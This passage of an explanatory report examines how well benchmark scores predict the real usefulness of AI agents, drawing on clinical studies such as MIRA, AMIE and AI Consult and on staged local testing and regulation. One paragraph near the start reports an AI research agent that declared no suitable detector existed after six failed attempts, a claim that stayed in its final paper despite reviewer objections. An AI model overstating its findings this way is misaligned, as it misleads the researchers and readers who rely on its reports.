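Software has automatic checks too, but the merge study showed how much they miss. A test suite tries a limited number of inputs, while a proof covers every case the theorem describes. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof. Style also matters less for proofs, because an ugly proof still settles the question. Other people have to build on merged code for years, so a maintainer has good reason to refuse a correct but confusing change.

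Much of the research on an open problem has also been done before an agent starts. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly and agreed that it mattered long before any AI worked on it. An agent needed no laboratory or dataset and didn't have to decide what evidence would count. Solving such a problem takes a great deal of originality, which makes it hard to argue that AI systems can only recombine known methods. But it doesn't test whether they can find questions worth asking, which mathematicians spend much of their careers doing.

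The solved problems also don't give a success rate, because announcements seldom include how many other problems the agent tried. This hardly matters to someone who just wants the theorem, since failed attempts use only computing time, but someone planning a research programme needs to know whether the next problem will take a day or never be solved.

In the shadow evaluation, which had no such check, the agent that worked on predictions from tables tried six hand-designed statistics and, when they all failed, concluded that no suitable detector existed. A proof assistant would have rejected that conclusion, because a mathematical claim that something is impossible needs its own proof. The agent's own AI reviewer objected that the six negative results didn't establish the claim, as the human expert did later, but the claim stayed in the final paper.

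## Comparing clinical scores with patient care

The closest thing to a check on a clinical decision is what happens to the patient afterwards, since medicine has no equivalent of a proof assistant. Most comparisons of AI with doctors don't measure that outcome. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, lists eight recent studies in which language models matched or beat clinicians. It adds that most of them used simulated or carefully edited cases, and that the results don't establish that the models are safe or effective in real care.

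A model with a high score helps a patient only if it can handle the information available in a real case, someone uses its advice well, and the resulting treatment works better than the care the patient would otherwise have received. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time.

### An agent and ten physicians on the same cases

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, reported one of the strongest results in simulation. Their agent, MIRA, runs on two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and works in a sandboxed record system built on FHIR, the interface that *PhysicianBench* also uses. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), MIRA has eleven tools and can take more than 85,000 actions, including ordering tests and scans, prescribing drugs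 and admitting the patient.

The test used 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a US academic hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. A language model played the patient and answered from the documented history. Ten physicians worked on 311 of the cases with the same tools and simulated patient, but through a graphical interface.

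MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. It also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while they requested 38.3%. If both accuracy figures refer to the 311 shared cases, MIRA got about 30 more diagnoses right.

### What the referees objected to

Nature published the referees' reports and the authors' replies, which show how much a comparison with doctors can depend on the scoring. In the first version of the paper, MIRA correctly prescribed 94.6% of the drugs patients had been taking before admission, and the physicians 5.1%. Some physicians had written "continue home meds", a common shorthand in emergency departments, and the grader gave them no credit. One referee said the gap measured compliance with a prompt rather than clinical competence.

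Ferber and colleagues then counted the shorthand as a full match. With that change, a second group of physicians differed from the hospital's record in 11.5% of decisions. If the figures are comparable, MIRA's lead shrank from almost 90 points to about six. The authors replied that the change left their results largely unaffected, which is true of MIRA's higher ranking but hardly of the size of its lead.

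The referees also thought the physicians were unrepresentative. The original six were four residents and two specialists, none board-certified in emergency medicine. Ferber and colleagues replied that Germany has no such certification and that residents do most of the daily work in its emergency departments. They also recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience, who diagnosed more accurately than the first group but still did worse than MIRA on most measures. This answers much of the objection, although four is a small sample.

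One referee wanted the physicians to rate how realistic the simulation was. The authors declined because too much time had passed for reliable answers, and argued that the physicians' success in completing the cases was strong implicit validation. That argument is weak because people can complete a task that barely resembles their job.

Other objections concerned the choice of cases. Reviewers who knew each patient's diagnosis checked that the first day's information was enough to reach it, and they dropped 26 of 600 cases because data were missing. The check is reasonable, since a pneumonia case without a chest image would be a poor test. But it also ensures that every remaining case can be diagnosed from the first day's information, which a doctor on duty can't assume.

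Every patient in the dataset had also needed admission. Ferber and colleagues therefore constructed 80 more cases, including some in which the patient should be sent home, and MIRA identified every patient who needed admission. An agent that admitted everyone would do equally well on that measure, so readers also need the number of unnecessary admissions to interpret it.

The simulated patient drew its answers from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the case is understood. A referee worried that this made it a "perfect historian", who describes an illness more clearly than a sick person would. The authors audited its answers and also tested MIRA with simulated patients who denied being ill, feared the worst or had trouble with the language. MIRA maintained its accuracy. The referee accepted the new evidence but noted that only a prospective trial, which follows new patients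 as they arrive, could remove the limitation entirely.

MIRA also requested about 51% of the blood tests in the hospital's records, while the two groups of physicians requested 28% and 35%. The same referee objected that an agent that becomes more accurate by ordering more tests is "just expensive". The authors showed that the extra orders were for blood tests, which do little harm, not scans. MIRA still ordered fewer blood tests than the hospital had.

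This difference may explain part of MIRA's lead in diagnosis. Another physician, who was given all the information from the first day, agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90 cases checked. The physicians in the simulation, who had to request each piece of information, were right only 78.1% of the time. Many of their errors probably happened because they never requested the relevant information, unless seeing the recorded diagnosis influenced the checking physician. A real emergency department often collects much of this information routinely, so MIRA's thoroughness might help less there.

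The referees eventually supported publication. The researchers had checked their LLM judges against a physician, reviewed the safety of MIRA's prescriptions and acknowledged that GPT-4o might have been trained on the public dataset. Further simulation could not settle the remaining objections.

### Right answers without the picture

A model can also reach the right diagnosis in a way that would fail with a slightly different patient. Gu (2025) tested for this by removing or changing parts of medical questions and looking at how the models reached their answers. A later version with a different list of models, *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026.

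Many of the questions came from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and combined a written case with an image. In the preprint, GPT-5's results were typical of the stronger models.

| Questions | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | Image removed | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | Image removed | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, image essential | Image removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
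| NEJM, image essential, shown without it | All four wrong options replaced | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| NEJM, image essential, shown with it | All four wrong options replaced | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| NEJM | Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 lost less than four points on the JAMA questions when it could not see the images. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study found that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can read images.

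In the third row, GPT-5 got 37.7% right without the image, when guessing would give 20%, even though the researchers had picked these questions because they required the image. When they replaced the wrong options with other plausible ones, the model's accuracy fell to exactly 20%. It had more likely picked up a pattern in the original options, or seen the questions in training, than made a legitimate inference from the patient's age and history. If the history had pointed to the right answer, some of the advantage should have survived, unless the new options happened to fit the history equally well.

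In the last test, the researchers changed the image so that a different option became correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell by 32 points. Gu takes this as a sign that models rely on memorised links between images and answers. The fall shows a serious weakness, but a model that only repeated memorised answers would have scored close to zero. The written case still described the original patient, so a doctor might have hesitated too. Doctors' scores on the same questions would show how much of the fall was due to the model rather than the altered questions.

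The researchers also read the models' explanations. Some correct answers relied on features that were not in the image, and when a model misread an image, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. This matters for supervision because a doctor with little time may judge an answer by whether the explanation sounds right.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) extends this kind of test to MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and to the open-ended cases in HealthBench. In the MedQA audit, the researchers first asked each of 16 models the original questions and kept only the ones that model answered correctly. Scores can then only fall, and some of the drop would occur by chance even if the questions stayed the same. Running the original questions a second time would measure that part of the drop.

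Gu's results come from models that are now generations old. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and current models may not lose the same number of points. But the weakness has not disappeared, because newer agents also did poorly with CT and MRI scans in *HealthAgentBench*.

Accuracy scores can also hide differences in safety. The Nature Medicine commentary describes NOHARM, a benchmark in which specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultations for benefit and harm. Across 31 models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's safety correlated only moderately with its scores on existing tests of medicine and general ability.

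### Consultations with actors

Google has tested its conversational medical system, AMIE, with actors instead of simulated patients. Both AMIE and primary care physicians consulted with the actors by text. The results below are from the commentary.

| Trial | Physicians | Measure | Physicians' result | AMIE's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 scenarios (2025) | 20 | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
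| Consultations with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents (2026) | 19 | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
| 100 scenarios with several visits (2026) | 21 | Appropriate management plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

Using actors as patients partly addresses the referee's objection to MIRA, since a person doesn't recite a discharge summary. AMIE's lead also held across three versions of the system and three kinds of task. But the physicians had to use text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, and they couldn't examine the patient or hear their tone of voice. The format probably hindered them more than it hindered a language model. According to Nature Asia, the researchers who ran the most recent trial say AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care. None of these trials could measure an effect on health, because the actors weren't ill.

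Another study in the commentary used 76 real emergency cases. At triage, OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of them (about 51 cases), compared with 55.3% (about 42) for physicians. The sample is small and the model worked only from text, but the result is some evidence that language models can do well on real cases as well as invented ones.

### When a doctor uses the model

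Developers generally don't propose that these systems work alone. In TU Dresden's announcement, Jakob Kather, who led the MIRA team, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says that physicians will always remain responsible. EMJ's *AI Agents Transforming Clinical Decision Support* reports that the researchers see MIRA working under supervision, either carrying out routine tasks or making recommendations for a physician to approve. The relevant measure would then be how well a physician performs with MIRA, but the main comparison was between physicians and MIRA working separately.

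Three studies in the commentary tested all three arrangements with older models. The last column below divides the physicians' gain from using the AI by the AI's lead over them when it worked alone.

| Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that physicians gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases (GPT-4, 50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, 5 cases (GPT-4, 92 physicians) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
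| Listing possible diagnoses, 302 cases (Google's PaLM 2, 20 physicians) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

In the first study, physicians improved by two points when they had access to a system that scored 18 points higher than they did. Perhaps they didn't ask it the right questions, or they trusted their own diagnosis when it disagreed. The second study had a very different result even though it also used GPT-4. In management decisions, the AI may have more chances to remind doctors of something they forgot, which is easier to accept than a contradiction. The shares are rough because the AI led by only eight points in the second study, and the studies used few cases.

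If these shares applied to MIRA's 9.7-point lead in diagnosis, physicians working with it would gain somewhere between one and nine points, which is too wide a range to plan with. The range also leaves out errors that a tired physician might approve because the agent proposed them.

### When a patient uses the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested members of the public, who lack doctors' knowledge of which facts matter. They gave 1,298 participants written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do next, such as treating the problem at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally choose.

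When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Most of the 60-point fall must have happened in the conversation, because gaps in the models' medical knowledge can't explain it. Users often left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests with language models playing the users predicted these failures. Because the study included both real and simulated users, it provides some of the most direct evidence for the doubts about simulated patients.

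The participants were healthy and had read about their symptoms on a screen. Someone in pain might describe the problem more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The study measured the participants' answers, not their health. Its models are also old, and developers can train models to ask for missing information. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, so even a small improvement could help many people. A fair test of OpenAI's claim would repeat the randomised comparison with the new model and real users.

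### A second reader in Nairobi clinics

Given these results, a sceptic would expect little from language models in ordinary clinics. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, gives further reasons for doubt: a lack of randomised trials, a poor return on investment compared with, say, a new scanner, and tools that don't fit the way clinicians work. Reiter thinks researchers are fixated on helping with decisions, while clinicians want help with administration. Reiter also notes that a leading US research hospital and an Indian primary health centre need different solutions, so a result from MIMIC-IV may not hold in most of the world's clinics.

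One of MIRA's referees mentioned OpenAI's work with Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, as an example of the field moving into real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the record as the clinician wrote it and raised an alert when it found a possible mistake. The clinician decided how to respond, and the tool placed no orders.

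The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 25 would have one with it.

GPT-4o helped Penda's clinicians but did not help the public in the study by Bean and colleagues, and no benchmark score for the model could have predicted both results. The design of the product probably explains much of the difference. AI Consult read the record itself, so nobody had to work out what to ask, and its users were trained clinicians who could tell whether an alert made sense.

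The physicians who looked for errors judged written records, and a clinician who receives alerts may write fuller notes without treating patients any better. Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they were doing after the visit and found no significant difference between the groups. The tool may still have had an effect, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover with or without it.

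A standard approximation shows how large such a study would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when an outcome affects an average share p of patients, each group needs about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d².

Suppose 4% of patients are no better a week after the visit, and an AI tool would reduce this to 3.5%. Then p is 0.0375 and d is 0.005, so each group needs about 23,000 patients, or 46,000 in all. The number would be higher if patients of the same clinician tended to have similar results. Researchers who count errors need far fewer visits because errors are much more common than lasting harm.

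### A trial that followed patients after screening

Evidence from cancer screening goes further, though the AI was a specialised tool for reading mammograms and not an agent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it, and there was no increase in false alarms.

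Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed before the women's next screening. These cancers, which include those that screening missed, are often aggressive. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 106,000 women. The trial is good evidence that the software did not make screening worse, but weaker evidence that it spared women a late diagnosis. It did not establish whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

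The trial tested the software, the radiologists who used it and the effect on the women in a single experiment. For language models, the evidence comes from separate studies of different systems. MIRA and AMIE made better decisions than physicians in tests that could not affect any patient's health. AI Consult reduced errors in real clinics, but its effect on patients' health is uncertain. Nobody can safely combine these results into a forecast, because people vary so much in how much they benefit from a model's advice.

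AI can also do better in practice than its scores suggest. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper, argues that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past cases have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. AI Consult may belong to the second group, since its model, GPT-4o, was already far from the strongest by the end of 2025. A hospital that chose tools by leaderboard rank could have rejected it.

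## Deciding on use from a benchmark score

A hospital or laboratory with a benchmark score still has to find out whether the agent would be useful for its own work. It can compare the benchmark with the job, run the agent on local past cases, run it alongside staff without acting on its output, let it act under review, run a controlled trial, and test it again whenever the model changes. The early steps need few resources and can't hurt anyone, and they should rule out most unsuitable agents before those agents affect a patient or a published result.

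Someone should write down beforehand what result would end the process, because it is easy to find reasons to continue once a project is under way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering something similar for medical device makers in a discussion paper published in August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers would settle the scope of testing, the scoring rubrics, the expert judges and the pass mark in advance, according to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

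### Before the agent can affect anyone

The first step needs only the benchmark's documentation and someone who knows the job. That person lists what the agent will receive, what it may change, who will use its output, how much time and money it gets, and what would happen if it made a mistake. They should then compare the list with the part of the benchmark closest to the job, because scores can vary by task. *Measuring what Matters* cites results in which leading models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on clinical documentation but 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work. It also cites a review of 53 medical benchmarks, of which 94% did not test robustness and 96% did not test how a model handles uncertainty, so the comparison will usually have gaps. Good reasons to reject the agent at this step are that the job depends on something agents do badly, such as reading CT scans, or that nobody would be able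 to catch a mistake. A low score alone is not a good reason, because an agent that usually fails can still save time.

Testing the agent on the organisation's own past cases shows whether the score holds up with its patients, codes and habits. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation in health care should be local and specific to the task. The test cases should be consecutive, since staff who pick them by hand tend to remember the interesting ones. Each record should end at the moment of the decision, because later notes often reveal the answer. It also helps to delete a test result from some records to see whether the agent notices the gap or invents a value.

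A hundred cases are enough for a rough estimate of the success rate. If the agent gets 46 right, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 56%. Even if it makes no dangerous mistakes in those cases, the true rate of dangerous mistakes could be as high as 3%. The organisation should stop if the success rate is clearly too low to save time, or if the agent makes dangerous mistakes that a busy reader would probably miss.

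In the third step, the agent works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. FDA's paper calls this "shadow deployment" (unrelated to the shadow evaluations of unpublished papers). This step shows how the agent handles live records, which may lag behind what staff have done, unlike the completed records of past cases. It also shows whether the agent has the permissions it needs and finishes before the doctor has to decide. Someone should still read the output the same day and have a rule for what to do if the agent spots a danger that staff have missed. The organisation should stop if the agent does much worse than it did on past cases and nobody can fix the cause, or if its answers regularly come too late.

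### What a reviewer costs and catches

A silent run can't show how staff respond to the agent's work. That requires giving them its drafts to approve or reject. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend that a clinician explicitly approve every high-impact action and that hospitals track how often staff override the agent. The override rate is hard to interpret alone, since a low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that staff don't read them properly.

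The following example is invented. A task takes a clinician 30 minutes. Checking the agent's draft takes 8 minutes, and if the draft is wrong, the clinician does the whole task again by hand. Suppose the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the best model's score on *PhysicianBench*. If the clinician recognises every wrong draft, the expected time per case is

8 + (1 − 0.46) × 30 = 24.2 minutes.

The agent saves almost 6 minutes per case on average, even though it fails more than half the time. It saves time as long as its success rate is above 27%, which is the time needed to check its work (8 minutes) divided by the time the task takes by hand (30 minutes).

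However, clinicians will miss some wrong drafts. Of 1,000 drafts, 540 are wrong, and if checking catches 90% of those, 54 still go out with an error. Nobody redoes those 54, so the average time falls to 22.6 minutes, and a clinic that measured only speed would count each missed error as time saved.

If the agent's success rate is p and the clinician catches a share d of its wrong drafts, the time per case is 8 + 30(1 − p)d minutes, and the number of errors per 1,000 cases is 1,000(1 − p)(1 − d). The table changes one number at a time.

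| Change | Minutes per case | Errors sent out per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None (46% success, 90% caught, 8-minute check) | 22.6 | 54 |
| Agent succeeds 73% of the time | 15.3 | 27 |
| Clinician catches 95% of wrong drafts | 23.4 | 27 |
| Clinician catches 70% of wrong drafts | 19.3 | 162 |
| Checking takes 4 minutes | 18.6 | 54 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | 29.6 | 54 |

Raising the reviewer's detection rate by five percentage points prevents as many errors as raising the agent's success rate by 27 points. The benchmark score has a large effect on how much time the agent saves, but the detection rate can matter more for safety. Detection may also fall as the agent improves, because people who see mostly good drafts may check them less carefully. If a better agent succeeded 80% of the time but detection fell to 70%, 60 cases in 1,000 would go out with an error, more than with the weaker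 agent.

Whether 54 errors are too many depends on how often clinicians make mistakes without the agent. If they do so in 3% of cases, they make 30 errors in 1,000 cases. With the agent, the total is about 69, which includes the 54 wrong drafts they miss and 15 errors they make when redoing the ones they catch. They would have to catch about 97% of the wrong drafts to bring the total down to 30.

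The example overstates the time a clinician would spend if many wrong drafts need only a small repair. If half of the wrong drafts took 5 minutes to fix, a clinician who caught every wrong draft would spend about 17.5 minutes per case. The example also counts all errors equally, whether or not they could harm a patient.

Most clinics could easily measure the times but would not know the detection rate, because staff can't record errors they don't notice. To estimate it, a clinic could have a second clinician recheck a random sample of approved drafts. In the example, clinicians approve 514 drafts and 54 of them are wrong, so a sample of 100 should contain about ten errors. The clinic could also plant wrong drafts to see how many clinicians catch, and intercept any they approve before those drafts take effect. The clinic should stop using the agent if it saves no time once redone work is included,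 or if more errors reach patients than before and better checking doesn't fix the problem.

### When to run a trial

Even careful measurements of an agent used under review don't show what would have happened without it. Staff may have been getting faster anyway, or the keenest clinicians may have volunteered. People's impressions of the agent's effect are also unreliable, as METR's first trial with software developers showed. A controlled trial provides the missing comparison by randomly assigning who works with the agent. Randomising clinicians or whole clinics is often better than randomising patients, because a doctor can apply what they learned from the agent to patients in the comparison group.

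A trial is expensive, and not every use needs one. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper ranks risk by both how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, and emphasises that some devices may not need a prospective clinical study. By the same reasoning, a hospital could probably skip the trial for an agent that drafts appointment letters, but not for one that adjusts insulin doses.

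The organisers should have someone outside the project review the results partway through and stop the trial if patients in the agent group are coming to more harm, or if the results already rule out a benefit large enough to justify the cost. An inconclusive trial neither shows that the agent is useless nor justifies wider use.

### After each model change

A trial tests one version of an agent, and the supplier may replace the underlying model a month later. The organisation should therefore keep a fixed set of local cases and rerun them after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

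The total score can hide important changes. Suppose the old version passes 150 of 200 cases and the new one passes 156. The new version might pass 18 cases that the old one failed and fail 12 that the old one passed. Staff have learned where the old version tends to go wrong and won't know to look for the 12 new failures. It would be sensible to read those 12 before switching, and to keep the old version if any could seriously harm someone. A short silent run is also worthwhile after a major change. Between changes, regular checks of approved drafts can show whether the patients have changed or reviewers have become more or less careful.

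Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device maker can use its first application to describe some future changes and how it will test them. It then doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan. Planning is harder if another company controls the model, and the 2026 discussion paper includes a question about how device makers should detect that company's changes.

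FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The argument for this is that no test can cover everything people might type into an open-ended system. But monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, and in the example above most missed errors would never appear in a routine report. The trade-off makes most sense where mistakes show up quickly and someone can reverse them. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA's device centre has suggested it before but has been reluctant to adopt it.

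### What regulators ask for now

In the US, decision-support software for clinicians falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review, and software that advises patients counts as a device. An agent that placed orders on its own would presumably fail the criteria too. The discussion paper on generative AI is neither guidance nor policy, and it had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. In the EU, the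 AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose, and its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management and human oversight. The amended law will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. DECIDE-AI, a voluntary guideline for reporting small early studies of AI decision support in live care, covers safety problems and how people used the system as well as its accuracy.

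### Research, where checking can cost as much as the work

A laboratory can follow the same steps, using finished analyses that it hasn't published as its past cases. In a silent run, the agent and an analyst work on the same new data without seeing each other's results. The main difference is how long review takes. If an analysis takes 20 hours and the only convincing check is to repeat it independently, the check also takes 20 hours. The break-even success rate is then 100%, so even a perfect agent saves no time. If a check takes 10 hours, the agent has to get more than half of its analyses right to save time.

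A researcher can instead run partial checks by shuffling the data so that no real effect remains, or adding an effect of known size, and seeing what the agent reports. These tests take little time and catch some serious faults, but they won't reveal that the agent chose the wrong control group. Missed errors can do harm for years because other researchers may build on the result.

A survey of 637 scientists suggests that checking and testing are already a constraint. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the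 seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking has a net saving of just over five hours.

About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These are scientists' own estimates, from a study co-led by a company that sells AI. As Hall notes, the researchers also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. That could inflate the average time saved, but it is less clear that it would lead scientists to report a growing backlog that didn't exist. The reported shift also makes sense, since AI can produce hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can grow cells.

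A laboratory should therefore find out which stage limits its output before it chooses an agent. Suppose the laboratory has six new ideas a week and can test five. If an agent doubled the number of ideas, the backlog would grow by seven a week instead of one. It could help much more to have an agent that picks better ideas. If the share that work out rose from 10% to 15%, the laboratory would get 50% more findings from the same number of experiments. To find out whether the agent picks better ideas, the laboratory would also have to test some that the agent rejected.
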